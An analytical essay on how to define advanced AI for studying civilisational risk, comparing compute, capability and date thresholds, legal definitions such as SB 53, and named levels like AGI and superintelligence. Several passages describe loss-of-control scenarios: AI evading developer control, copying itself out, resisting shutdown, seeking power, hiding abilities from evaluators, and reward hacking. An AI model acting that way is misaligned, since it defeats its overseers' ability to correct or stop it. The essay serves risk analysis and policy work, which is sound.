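# Defining advanced AI for the analysis of civilisational risk: capability, compute or date

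## What a definition of advanced AI has to do

"Advanced AI" is a loose term for artificial intelligence systems that can do far more than ordinary software. People use it most when asking whether AI could cause civilisational harm, meaning human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or a collapse from which society might not recover. Anyone who estimates that risk, forecasts it or writes rules against it has to say which systems they mean. They usually define them by capability (what a system can do when its users or testers make good use of it), by compute (how much calculation went into training it), or by date (when it came out, or when people expect it).

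Definitions based on capability, compute and date can classify the same model differently. Anthropic, a US developer, released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. A month later, *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed it among seven state-of-the-art models. It was therefore advanced under a definition based on capability.

The model probably did not count as advanced by compute, at least under the threshold in California's and New York's laws, which is 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Anthropic has not published a figure for this model. But its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year fell below the threshold, including some that pushed the frontier, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Commenting under backslashN's *Shortform*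 (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov made an outsider's reasonable guess that this covered the Opus models from about 4.5 to 4.8, and that the later Mythos and Fable models may well have used more compute.

Whether a date-based definition covers a model depends on how the rule is worded. "Released in 2026 or later" covers Opus 4.7 permanently. "The newest generation" covered it in spring 2026 but no longer did by December, when Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 were out, although the model itself had not changed.

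### The basic terms

A model is a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A system is a model plus whatever developers build around it, such as tools, memory and permission to operate a computer. Sexton points out that OpenAI Codex and Claude Cowork are agentic systems, not frontier models, and that rules written for models will not cover them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes both models and systems in its definition.

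Training sets a model's parameters. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes its two main stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns to compress text, in effect by learning to predict it. Reinforcement learning then teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Inference happens after training, when the finished model answers or acts. Engineers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. This total excludes the computation used at inference, though a model can often do better on a problem by working on it longer.

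A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, which means that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. The paper combines many benchmarks into a single statistical scale, so that two models can be compared even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks.

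"Frontier" causes the most confusion. Sexton uses it for the most advanced models at a given time. The forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* gives the example of GPT-4, which was at the frontier when the post appeared but would leave it once a much stronger successor arrived. Other writers use the word for highly capable models that could have dangerous abilities, so a model can stay "frontier" long after better ones appear. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition: some people define the term by relative capability, some by capability plus risk, and some by training compute, while a few call the idea hype.

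"Advanced AI" has no settled meaning either. The forum post recommends it as a default because it is neutral and free of jargon, provided that writers define it. In the replies it reprints, one specialist uses the term for systems significantly more sophisticated than any that exist now, and another uses it for systems that stand out from nearly everything else existing at the time. Without a definition, the two could agree on a claim about advanced AI while referring to different systems.

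### From compute to capability to risk

A proxy is an easily measured stand-in for what one cares about. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that definitions built on nested proxies are especially likely to stop serving their original purpose.

Compute can be a mediocre proxy for risk even if it tracks capability fairly well and capability tracks risk fairly well. Suppose, for illustration, that compute correlates with capability at 0.8, and capability with risk at 0.7. If compute affects risk only through capability, and the relations are roughly linear, then compute correlates with risk at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Squaring that gives about 0.31, so compute would account for less than a third of the variation in risk.

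Training compute is linked to capability, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls it a useful proxy for what models can do. The link weakens when developers find better methods, or when their gains come from a stage of training that the measure leaves out. The second problem became clear in late 2026, after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Loss is the error a raw model makes in predicting text, so lower is better. It should be a better guide to capability than a FLOP count because it reflects improvements in pretraining method as well as scale.

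Pretraining loss still puts models in the wrong order. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score inferred from many benchmarks, and IT之家 gave the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902) but very different capability scores (127, 142.5 and 149). GPT-4.5 has a markedly better loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit set anywhere between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scores 12 points higher. This happens because reinforcement learning can greatly raise capability without changing pretraining loss. The blogger thezvi also observed, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that OpenAI's own curve shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years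 apart.

Capability is also an imperfect guide to risk. A very capable model behind good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can download, and the forum post makes the related point that models behind the frontier reach a larger and more varied set of users. A measure also stops being a good one once people aim at it, which is known as Goodhart's law. A developer facing a cap on compute will learn to use it more sparingly. Kaplan expects a cap on pretraining to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach an agent to chase scores.

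The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds compares the points along this chain where a threshold could be set. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its brief concerns companies' own safety frameworks.

| Threshold | What it fixes | For it | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computation used in training | Simple to understand and measure | Misses small models with harmful abilities; floods evaluators with large harmless ones |
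| Capability | An ability that would be unacceptable without safeguards, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen | Closer to the hazard than compute; easier to measure than risk | Leaves out how people will use the system after release |
| Risk | The probability and size of a harm | The most direct link to effects on society | Little historical data, unfamiliar kinds of failure, disputed value judgements |
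| Outcome | An intolerable result, with the scenarios that lead to it | Durable scenarios; copes with abilities that serve both good and bad ends | Needs a test of whether the model uniquely enables the scenario |

Risk thresholds work in aviation, where regulators can set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have the data and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable data or understanding for AI, so the Forum settles on capability as the workable compromise, as do most company frameworks. The firms are choosing their own measure, but independent researchers had already reached much the same conclusion. Koessler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that compute, capability and risk thresholds have different functions and cannot replace one another. They would use compute as a first filter to mark models for closer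 scrutiny, and never as the direct basis for a high-stakes decision. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives compute the same limited role.

### What the definition is for

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, advises policymakers to choose a threshold that fits the purpose of the rule. A rule meant to spare start-ups would count employees or revenue, while one meant to discourage misuse would test for the abilities that people could misuse. The advice also applies outside law, because which error does the most harm depends on what the definition is for.

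An analyst who estimates the risk from advanced AI in effect sets the risk from everything outside that definition to zero. The more serious mistake is to leave out systems that could do the harm, because readers can discount a class that is too wide but cannot see what is missing from one that is too narrow. Older and cheaper models are the most likely to be left out. One of the specialists in the forum post cautions against speaking as if risk changes from non-catastrophic to catastrophic at a single identifiable point. Analysts can avoid this by treating the threshold in their definition as a convenience and checking how much their estimate changes when they move it.

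Forecasts suffer most from vagueness. Two people who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive can use a slightly odd threshold, so long as both can tell afterwards whether the world has crossed it. Precision also has drawbacks. Ajeya Cotra's test for "transformative AI", a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy, is far easier to check than "comparable to the industrial revolution", but it seems to underweight the possibility that AI transforms the world by destroying it.

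For a company deciding when to add safeguards, the worst error is to notice a dangerous capability too late. The Frontier Model Forum stresses that protections against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks may take considerable resources and lead time. If the company notices late, users may have the capability before the protections exist. Because a false alarm only leads to some extra testing, the company has reason to set the trigger somewhat below the dangerous level.

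A law has to tell firms whether it applies to them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how, when this is unclear, some firms overcomply out of caution while others unintentionally undercomply and face punishment. But a clear definition can still exclude cases it should cover. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the OpenAI hack reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold alone for leaving an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside regulation. Where a law asks only for reports and transparency, such gaps are probably worse than covering a few harmless models.

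Bans are the hardest case because errors in both directions are grave. Missing one system can defeat a ban's purpose, and including harmless systems forfeits their benefits and, most likely, public support. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute as the main trigger for a pause in AI development because it is objective and available early, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities cannot catch failures that nobody has thought of. Koessler and colleagues, by contrast, would not let compute determine so serious a decision. The objection to tests is a good one, but compute is no better at revealing unknown failures and, on Anthropic's account of its 2026 models, may not even identify the most capable systems. The pause proposal also relies on capability tests to adjust its compute threshold over time, so it keeps the same blind spots in a weaker form.

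### Five tests

A definition of advanced AI should track how dangerous a system is, keep its meaning over time and be hard to evade. People should also be able to apply it before training, and outsiders should be able to verify it. No measure does well on all five criteria.

Direct estimates of risk track the danger best, followed by capability and then compute, because compute is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that compute does not measure how developers distribute a model or how widely the economy adopts it.

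Timing nearly reverses that order. The report uses "determination time" to mean the moment when a quantity can first be measured. A developer can estimate training compute while drawing up the budget. Evaluation results are available only once the model exists, and its effects on society can be observed only once people are using it. A rule cannot sensibly require care in choosing training data if the developer learns only after release that the rule applies.

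Definitions based on compute are hard for outsiders to verify. Whoever runs a data centre could in principle check the total, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing regimes rely on figures that developers report about themselves. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated what Anthropic spent on training its models. Outsiders with access to a model can at least rerun a capability test. The California report describes an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope, and a great many decided that they were not.

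Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Epoch AI projects that more and more models will cross any fixed FLOP threshold as training runs grow, while better methods let highly capable models stay below it. US export controls had a similar problem in the 1990s and early 2000s, when they defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly. Eventually the unit became obsolete too, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years. A relative definition, such as the one in *Frontier AI Auditing* (performance "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art"), avoids this problem but has the opposite weakness. If models become dangerous and progress continues, the first dangerous ones will stop meeting the definition while remaining as dangerous as before.

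*Beyond Training* (2026) sets out four ways to evade a training threshold and still reach frontier capability, as described by Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work includes *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). A developer can fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse parts of earlier models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or train modestly and use an unusually large amount of compute for inference. The last is the hardest to prevent, because none of the regimes that *Beyond Training* surveys attaches any duty to inference. Pistillo and Villalobos would still rather repair compute thresholds than abandon them, since regulators can use a FLOP count to identify a potentially dangerous system early and with little effort.

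## From civilisational harm to the capabilities that could cause it

Anyone defining advanced AI should decide which harm the definition concerns before choosing a measure. They can then work back from that harm to the ways an AI could cause it, and from those to the capabilities the AI would need. Writers on extinction risk often skip these steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) found a notable lack of concrete accounts of how AI could get from its current capabilities to a catastrophic threat. Without such an account, it is hard to know which capabilities matter, and a definition may end up based on whatever is easiest to measure.

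### Two levels of harm

US law describes harm on a civilisational scale. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) quotes the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The Act defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation. A Senate version of the bill lists severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and threats from emerging technologies as examples. Permanent loss of human control is harm on the same scale even if everybody survives it, because people could no longer correct whatever came next.

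AI laws set the bar far lower. The text of California's SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

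- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, AEGIS, uses the same figures. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk is also imminent and comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

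The threshold of 50 people was a drafting choice. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gives it as 50. Both numbers are far below civilisational harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests grading severity in roughly tenfold bands, such as 0–10 deaths and 11–100 deaths. If the scale continues up to the world's population of about eight billion, it has ten bands, and 50 deaths falls in the second. California's threshold for damage, $1 billion, is also low by comparison. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses damage of more than $1 trillion, a thousand times as much, to mark the point where AI systems seek power in "high-impact" ways.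 In Carlsmith's argument, that point still comes a step before humanity loses power.

An analyst who uses the legal bar to study civilisational risk will therefore count many systems that could cause a serious disaster but not civilisational harm. Any probability given for "catastrophe" will be too high if readers take the word to mean extinction. The legal bar could also miss a gradual loss of control, or a hundred smaller attacks, if no single incident reached the required size. SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not count a federal government that used AI to entrench itself by lawful means.

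Using the civilisational bar in ordinary law would be worse, because a model that could help someone kill a million people might fall short of it, and regulators would be waiting for a kind of event that has no precedent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, distinguishes the two levels of harm. He compares current models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which can kill many people if firms design or run them badly. He expects that later systems may be more like weaponisable nuclear material and need stricter rules, as "a threat to humanity rather than 'just' a threat to public safety".

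The lower bar can still serve as an early warning of the higher one. A model that cannot help anyone kill 50 people is unlikely to help anyone kill billions. This works less well for loss of control, because a model that hides its abilities from evaluators could look harmless until late. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, observed in November that the incidents disclosed by leading labs had caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

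### Four routes

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) names four risks that it thinks frontier systems could plausibly create in the near term: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate or amplify the other three. Other lists are longer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that European rules add societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, and Raman and colleagues include discrimination and economic disruption. Those harms can be severe, but a path from them to extinction or collapse is harder to trace.

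An AI contributes to a biological attack by supplying skill that the attackers lack, so the minimum capability depends on what they could do without it. Raman and colleagues set the threshold at a model that is substantially more useful than the internet, the scientific literature and technical manuals for information, planning and execution. A detectable gain is not enough to meet this threshold; they give the example of a 10% gain on one dimension, such as accuracy, which might be detectable but not significant.

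The model does not have to be general, or able to act by itself, because the attacker provides the intention and does the physical work. Raman and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers made simple changes to a drug-discovery model. In under six hours it generated 40,000 toxic molecules, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Designing a molecule is much easier than making one, and this was chemistry rather than biology, but a narrow tool had still supplied part of what an attacker would need. To cause civilisational harm, the attacker would need enough help from the model to overcome a worldwide public health response, a much higher requirement than SB 53's.

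The choice of baseline matters because small increases in risk add up if each new model only has to be about as safe as the last. If each of ten releases is 10% more helpful to an attacker than the one before, the tenth is about 2.6 times as helpful as the starting point. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope and warn against it especially for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download, since nobody can recall them. SB 53 avoids the problem by excusing a model for giving out public information only if that information is available from a source other than a foundation model.

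A large-scale cyberattack requires an AI that can find and exploit weaknesses in important software faster than defenders can repair them. Raman and colleagues would also count a model that makes attacks cheap enough to threaten targets that attackers previously left alone. A specialised system would be enough if it could program, use tools and keep working at a problem. This is the most advanced of the four capabilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. Amodei treats the cyber risk as already present.

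The two levels of harm are probably also furthest apart for cyberattacks. One attack on a bank or a hospital network could do a billion dollars of damage. Society would collapse only if failures spread through power, food and medical supplies faster than people could restore them, and those people would have AI too. At the lower level, SB 53 counts a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so its definition may exclude an attack that a criminal closely directs.

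Loss of control requires the widest range of abilities. The AI has to get around its developer's controls, keep running, and withstand people who try to stop it and who will change their methods as they learn. That takes technical skill, planning and some understanding of people, but not competence at every human job. Raman and colleagues treat an AI's ability to self-replicate, or to copy itself out of its developer's computers, as intolerable, and would set the threshold several levels earlier to leave a margin of safety.

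Automating AI research requires only expertise in building better AI. It harms nobody directly, but it shortens the time to prepare for the other routes to harm. Suppose that a dangerous biological capability is 24 months away at the current pace, and that stockpiles and disease surveillance will take 18 months to build. These defences will be ready six months before the capability arrives. If automation triples the pace of AI research without speeding up work on the defences, the capability will arrive after eight months, ten months before they are ready. AEGIS, as CNA describes it, does not include research automation among the grounds for blocking a model, although Anthropic's own framework lists it. On that description, the government could not block a model until one of the other dangers was imminent, which might leave too little time to prepare.

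### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith's report gives the most careful account of the capabilities needed for loss of control. Its argument has six steps: by 2070, (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build a certain kind of AI; (2) people have strong incentives to do so; (3) safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive; (4) some of the unsafe ones seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage; (5) their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that outcome is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of the whole sequence at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% in May 2022.

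The kind of AI in question has three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. Examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
- Agentic planning: it has objectives, works out how to reach them using a model of how the world behaves, and acts on the resulting plans.
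- Strategic awareness: its picture of the world is good enough to predict fairly accurately what would follow if it gained and kept power over people and its real surroundings.

The definition requires only "some set of tasks", not all tasks, and many smaller systems working together can qualify if they almost fully automate the work. The system does not need to modify itself or have long-term goals. To be strategically aware, it must be able to predict the outcome of trying to prevent its own shutdown roughly as well as a person could, and it must use the same knowledge in its planning.

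The three properties are dangerous together because power is useful for almost any objective. A system that plans well and understands this has a reason to acquire power even if nobody gave it that goal. If its objective is faulty, people who try to correct the system are an obstacle to achieving that objective.

Removing one property at a time shows what each contributes. Without advanced capability, an agent might work out that it should avoid being switched off and try to, but fail because its operators are better than it at everything that matters. It could still do damage, but people could contain it.

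A system without agentic planning may be highly capable but not act on goals of its own. Carlsmith's example is a language model that produces an excellent business plan because a user asked for one, not to achieve an objective of its own. The argument about power therefore does not apply to it. A person could still carry out the plan, and a developer could put the same model inside software that makes it an agent.

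A system without strategic awareness can plan very well, but its model of the world leaves out human power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, models only the board, and Carlsmith thought that self-driving cars would lack strategic awareness too. A superhuman engineering system of this type might cause a terrible accident. The damage would be hard to clean up, like nuclear contamination, but nothing would be actively trying to stop people from cleaning it up.

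A power-seeking takeover requires all three of Carlsmith's conditions: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A model can help someone build a biological weapon without agentic planning or strategic awareness. The advanced capability condition is also too strict for this route, because a model can make a novice dangerous without outperforming the best experts. An analyst who applied Carlsmith's definition to every route would therefore leave out most of the risk from misuse.

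Carlsmith's definition leans towards what is necessary for the risk rather than what is sufficient, so it includes some systems that may not be very threatening. Carlsmith had never heard of a good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient, and doubted that one exists.

### Where concern should begin

Some researchers would start worrying at a fairly low level of capability. Narrow skills can be enough for misuse, developers can run many copies of a model, and wide access gives those skills to people whom no expert would agree to help. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue for the claim in the title of their paper for the research organisation RAND, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. Others would set the level high. They point out that much laboratory knowledge is tacit, learned by practice and not easily written down, and that even with skilled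 advice, an attacker would still need materials and equipment and would have to overcome human defences to cause a catastrophe.

Two studies from February 2026 support opposite sides. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without AI models. Their accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, and novices with AI often came close to human experts or passed them. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times seems to be an odds ratio; the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. AI made no clear difference on one long-form test, possibly because all participants had been given the key scientific paper.

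*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. Only 4 of the 77 with AI help completed the core sequence of tasks, against 5 of the 76 with only the internet. AI appeared to help with individual steps. Among participants who stayed to the end, 80% of those with AI managed to grow cells, compared with 62.5% of the others. But AI did not lead more novices to complete the full sequence, which is what the argument from tacit knowledge would predict.

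The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears, because so few people in either group succeeded. The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Raman and colleagues say a developer could compare either the average effect or the upper end of the interval with the threshold. If the threshold were a doubling of novices' success, the average effect in this trial would be below it but the upper end would be above it. They recommend a larger sample in such cases. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

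Arguments for a high threshold last longer when they rest on physical constraints than on what AI cannot yet do. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* stated that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies. Laboratory work, supply chains and the dispersal of the human population have changed much more slowly.

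In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), RAND's Michael Vermeer describes his team's attempt to disprove the hypothesis that AI could not conclusively threaten humanity with extinction. The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They concluded that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team found that engineered pandemics and deliberate, extreme heating of the climate were possible routes to extinction, but immensely difficult ones. An AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep going after society had collapsed.

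The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI in control of the world would need neither advanced weapons nor speed to kill everyone. Historical genocides show how much killing is possible with simple technology once one side has power over the other, and an AI that could not be removed would have no deadline. This is a good objection to requiring a single decisive weapon, but it does not show that gaining control is easy. To do that, an AI would still need many of the items on Vermeer's list, particularly physical systems and human helpers.

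Much of this disagreement is about which harm matters rather than about capability. Vermeer counted only human extinction and set aside the collapse of society, whereas the reply takes loss of control as the decisive event. Someone concerned about an attack that kills 50 people needs to ask only whether a model substantially helps the attacker, and the computer-based study is a reason to start watching at a low level. For civilisational harm, the obstacles cited in favour of a high line are real, but permanent loss of control should require less capability than extinction does. If the definition covered only AI able to kill everyone, people would probably recognise the danger after they had lost the power to act on it.

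### Why the level depends on the setting

The same capability can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another, which may be why nobody has found a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient. The number of copies and their speed matter because many fast copies of one skilled worker can produce as much as an organisation. Ten thousand copies that each match a competent programmer in skill, but work five times as fast, can do as much as 50,000 programmers on work that divides up well. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that capability and risk increasingly come from the computing power used to run a system and the software around the model, as well as from the model itself.

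Safeguards limit how much of a model's capability people with access can use. Raman and colleagues have little faith in safeguards, because users can bypass them through jailbreaks and anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training. They therefore recommend leaving a margin of safety, especially for models that anyone can download. They also suggest that a firm limit may have to come earlier for biological and similar weapons than for cyberattacks, because software companies can often patch a flaw quickly, while physical protection against a pathogen is slower and more expensive.

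Suppose a model scores 60 on a test of help with biological weapons, where 100 is the level of a human expert. In 2025 Raman and colleagues described Anthropic's red line as human-expert level, and suggested about half that level for a model with downloadable weights. Under these thresholds, the model would be below the line of 100 if the company kept it on its own servers, but above the line of about 50 if the company published the weights.

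A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the lines should differ. Suppose that 1,000 people try to misuse the model, that each one who gets past the safeguards has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe they could not otherwise have caused, and that society will tolerate a total risk of 1%.

| Setting | People who get past the safeguards | Catastrophes that society's defences prevent | Approximate risk | Compared with the 1% line |
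|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the company's servers; safeguards stop 99% | 10 | None | 0.1% | Below |
| On the company's servers; safeguards stop 80% | 200 | None | 2% | Above |
| Weights published | 1,000 | None | 10% | Above |
| Weights published; strong public defences | 1,000 | 95% | 0.5% | Below |

The model scores 60 in every row. On the company's servers, it stays below the line only as long as the safeguards stop more than nine in ten of the people trying to misuse it. A test of the model's biological knowledge cannot measure what share they stop. Better public defences can make even the published version tolerable, but they have to be in place before the release because the company cannot take the weights back.

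## Named levels of capability

Once an analyst has worked out roughly what an AI would need to be able to do to cause a given harm, the next step is to put that level into words. Many people have already tried. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It sorts them into four groups by what they focus on:

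- the nature of the system, such as whether it is general, autonomous or human-like ("artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence");
- the path by which developers might build it ("seed AI", a system good enough at programming AI to start a cycle of self-improvement);
- its effect on society ("transformative AI");
- particular dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking.

The most useful group of definitions depends on who needs one. People who want to build advanced AI need a description of their goal, so definitions by nature or path suit them. For people who study or regulate AI, the review generally favours definitions by effect or by dangerous ability, because a system can do great harm without being fully general. Terms such as "AGI" are still useful in public debate because most people have heard of them and leading AI companies use them to describe their own goals, which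 lets outsiders hold the companies to account for what they are trying to build.

A badly chosen term can defeat a rule. The review cites the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which banned countries from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. Terms for AI carry a further risk because courts in many countries give undefined words their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists meant.

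### From AGI to superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is probably the most familiar of these terms, and its definition is one of the least settled. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, describes it as AI that can apply its intelligence to about as wide a range of subjects as humans can. Some people have used the term for any single model that handles many tasks, but most reserve it for systems with at least human-level general competence.

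OpenAI's 2018 charter is more specific, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two requirements, that the system be good at many kinds of work and that it do that work without a person directing each step. The charter does not specify whether "most" refers to hours, wages or number of occupations, which humans the system has to outperform, or whether manual work counts. If manual work counts and makes up more than half of the total, no purely digital system could qualify.

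The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that had learned every profession during training but was slow to learn new skills could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI but not this one.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute doubts that a "human level" exists. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, gives two reasons. People differ enormously in their ability to do any given kind of mental work, and intelligence has many dimensions, so an AI will be far above people in some and well below them in others. His earlier essay *Close the Gates* (2024) separated generality from capability, arguing that general-purpose AI already existed and would simply become more powerful. The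 2025 chapter divides general-purpose AI into grades. "Human-competitive" systems perform tasks at an average human level, "expert-competitive" systems do most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy, and "full AGI" does roughly all intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts. Aguirre notes that other people call each of these grades AGI, which explains why some experts think AGI is decades away while others think it has arrived.

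"Human-level machine intelligence" and "high-level machine intelligence" share the abbreviation HLMI and come mainly from surveys of researchers. The best-known definition says HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, requires less. Machines must collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A single exception rules out HLMI under the first definition, while the second allows almost a tenth of tasks to remain beyond machines, possibly including the ones people most need in order to stay in control.

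Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI with an impact at least as big as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition avoids comparing AI with human ability, but leaves open what such a system could do and how anyone would recognise one before it had that impact.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use the same computer tools as a person working remotely, and completes tasks lasting days or weeks by itself. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Including the number of copies is an improvement, but it also means that whether a model qualifies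 could depend on how many chips its owner has free to run it.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses "top-expert-dominating AI" for a system that matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. This definition is close to Aguirre's full AGI. It sets a stricter standard for skill than Amodei's, since a system could surpass Nobel laureates in most sciences and still be worse than a good office manager at running an office.

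The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Humans" could mean the best individual in each field or humanity working together. Senator Bernie Sanders used the first sense when he proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, calling it a mind "smarter than any human", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Aguirre uses the second sense, which requires the system to outperform collective human expertise.

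A single system slightly better than the best human in every field would still face governments, armies and millions of skilled people, and they might well contain it. A system that outmatched humanity as a whole would be very hard to contain. Even so, the stricter definition is a poor threshold for warning of danger. People rarely combine more than a fraction of their abilities against a common threat, so an AI could win without being cleverer than all of them together.

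### Ability and effect

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, while most of the other terms describe abilities. This has the advantage of capturing what people care about. Nobody has to settle what intelligence is, and a system with an odd mix of skills still counts if it changes the world. Karnofsky argued that an AI able to automate research and development would be enough to cause explosive change, even if it did not qualify as AGI.

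The drawback is that people can confirm an effect only after it has happened, and the effect depends on much besides the AI. Suppose an AI system could double output in the parts of the economy that produce 40% of its value. Once everyone used it, total output would be 40% higher. If adoption took two years, the AI would add about 18 percentage points to annual growth. If it took ten years, the AI would add about 3.4 points, and over forty years it would add less than one. The same system would look like a new industrial revolution if adoption took two years, but might be hard to find in the statistics if it took forty.

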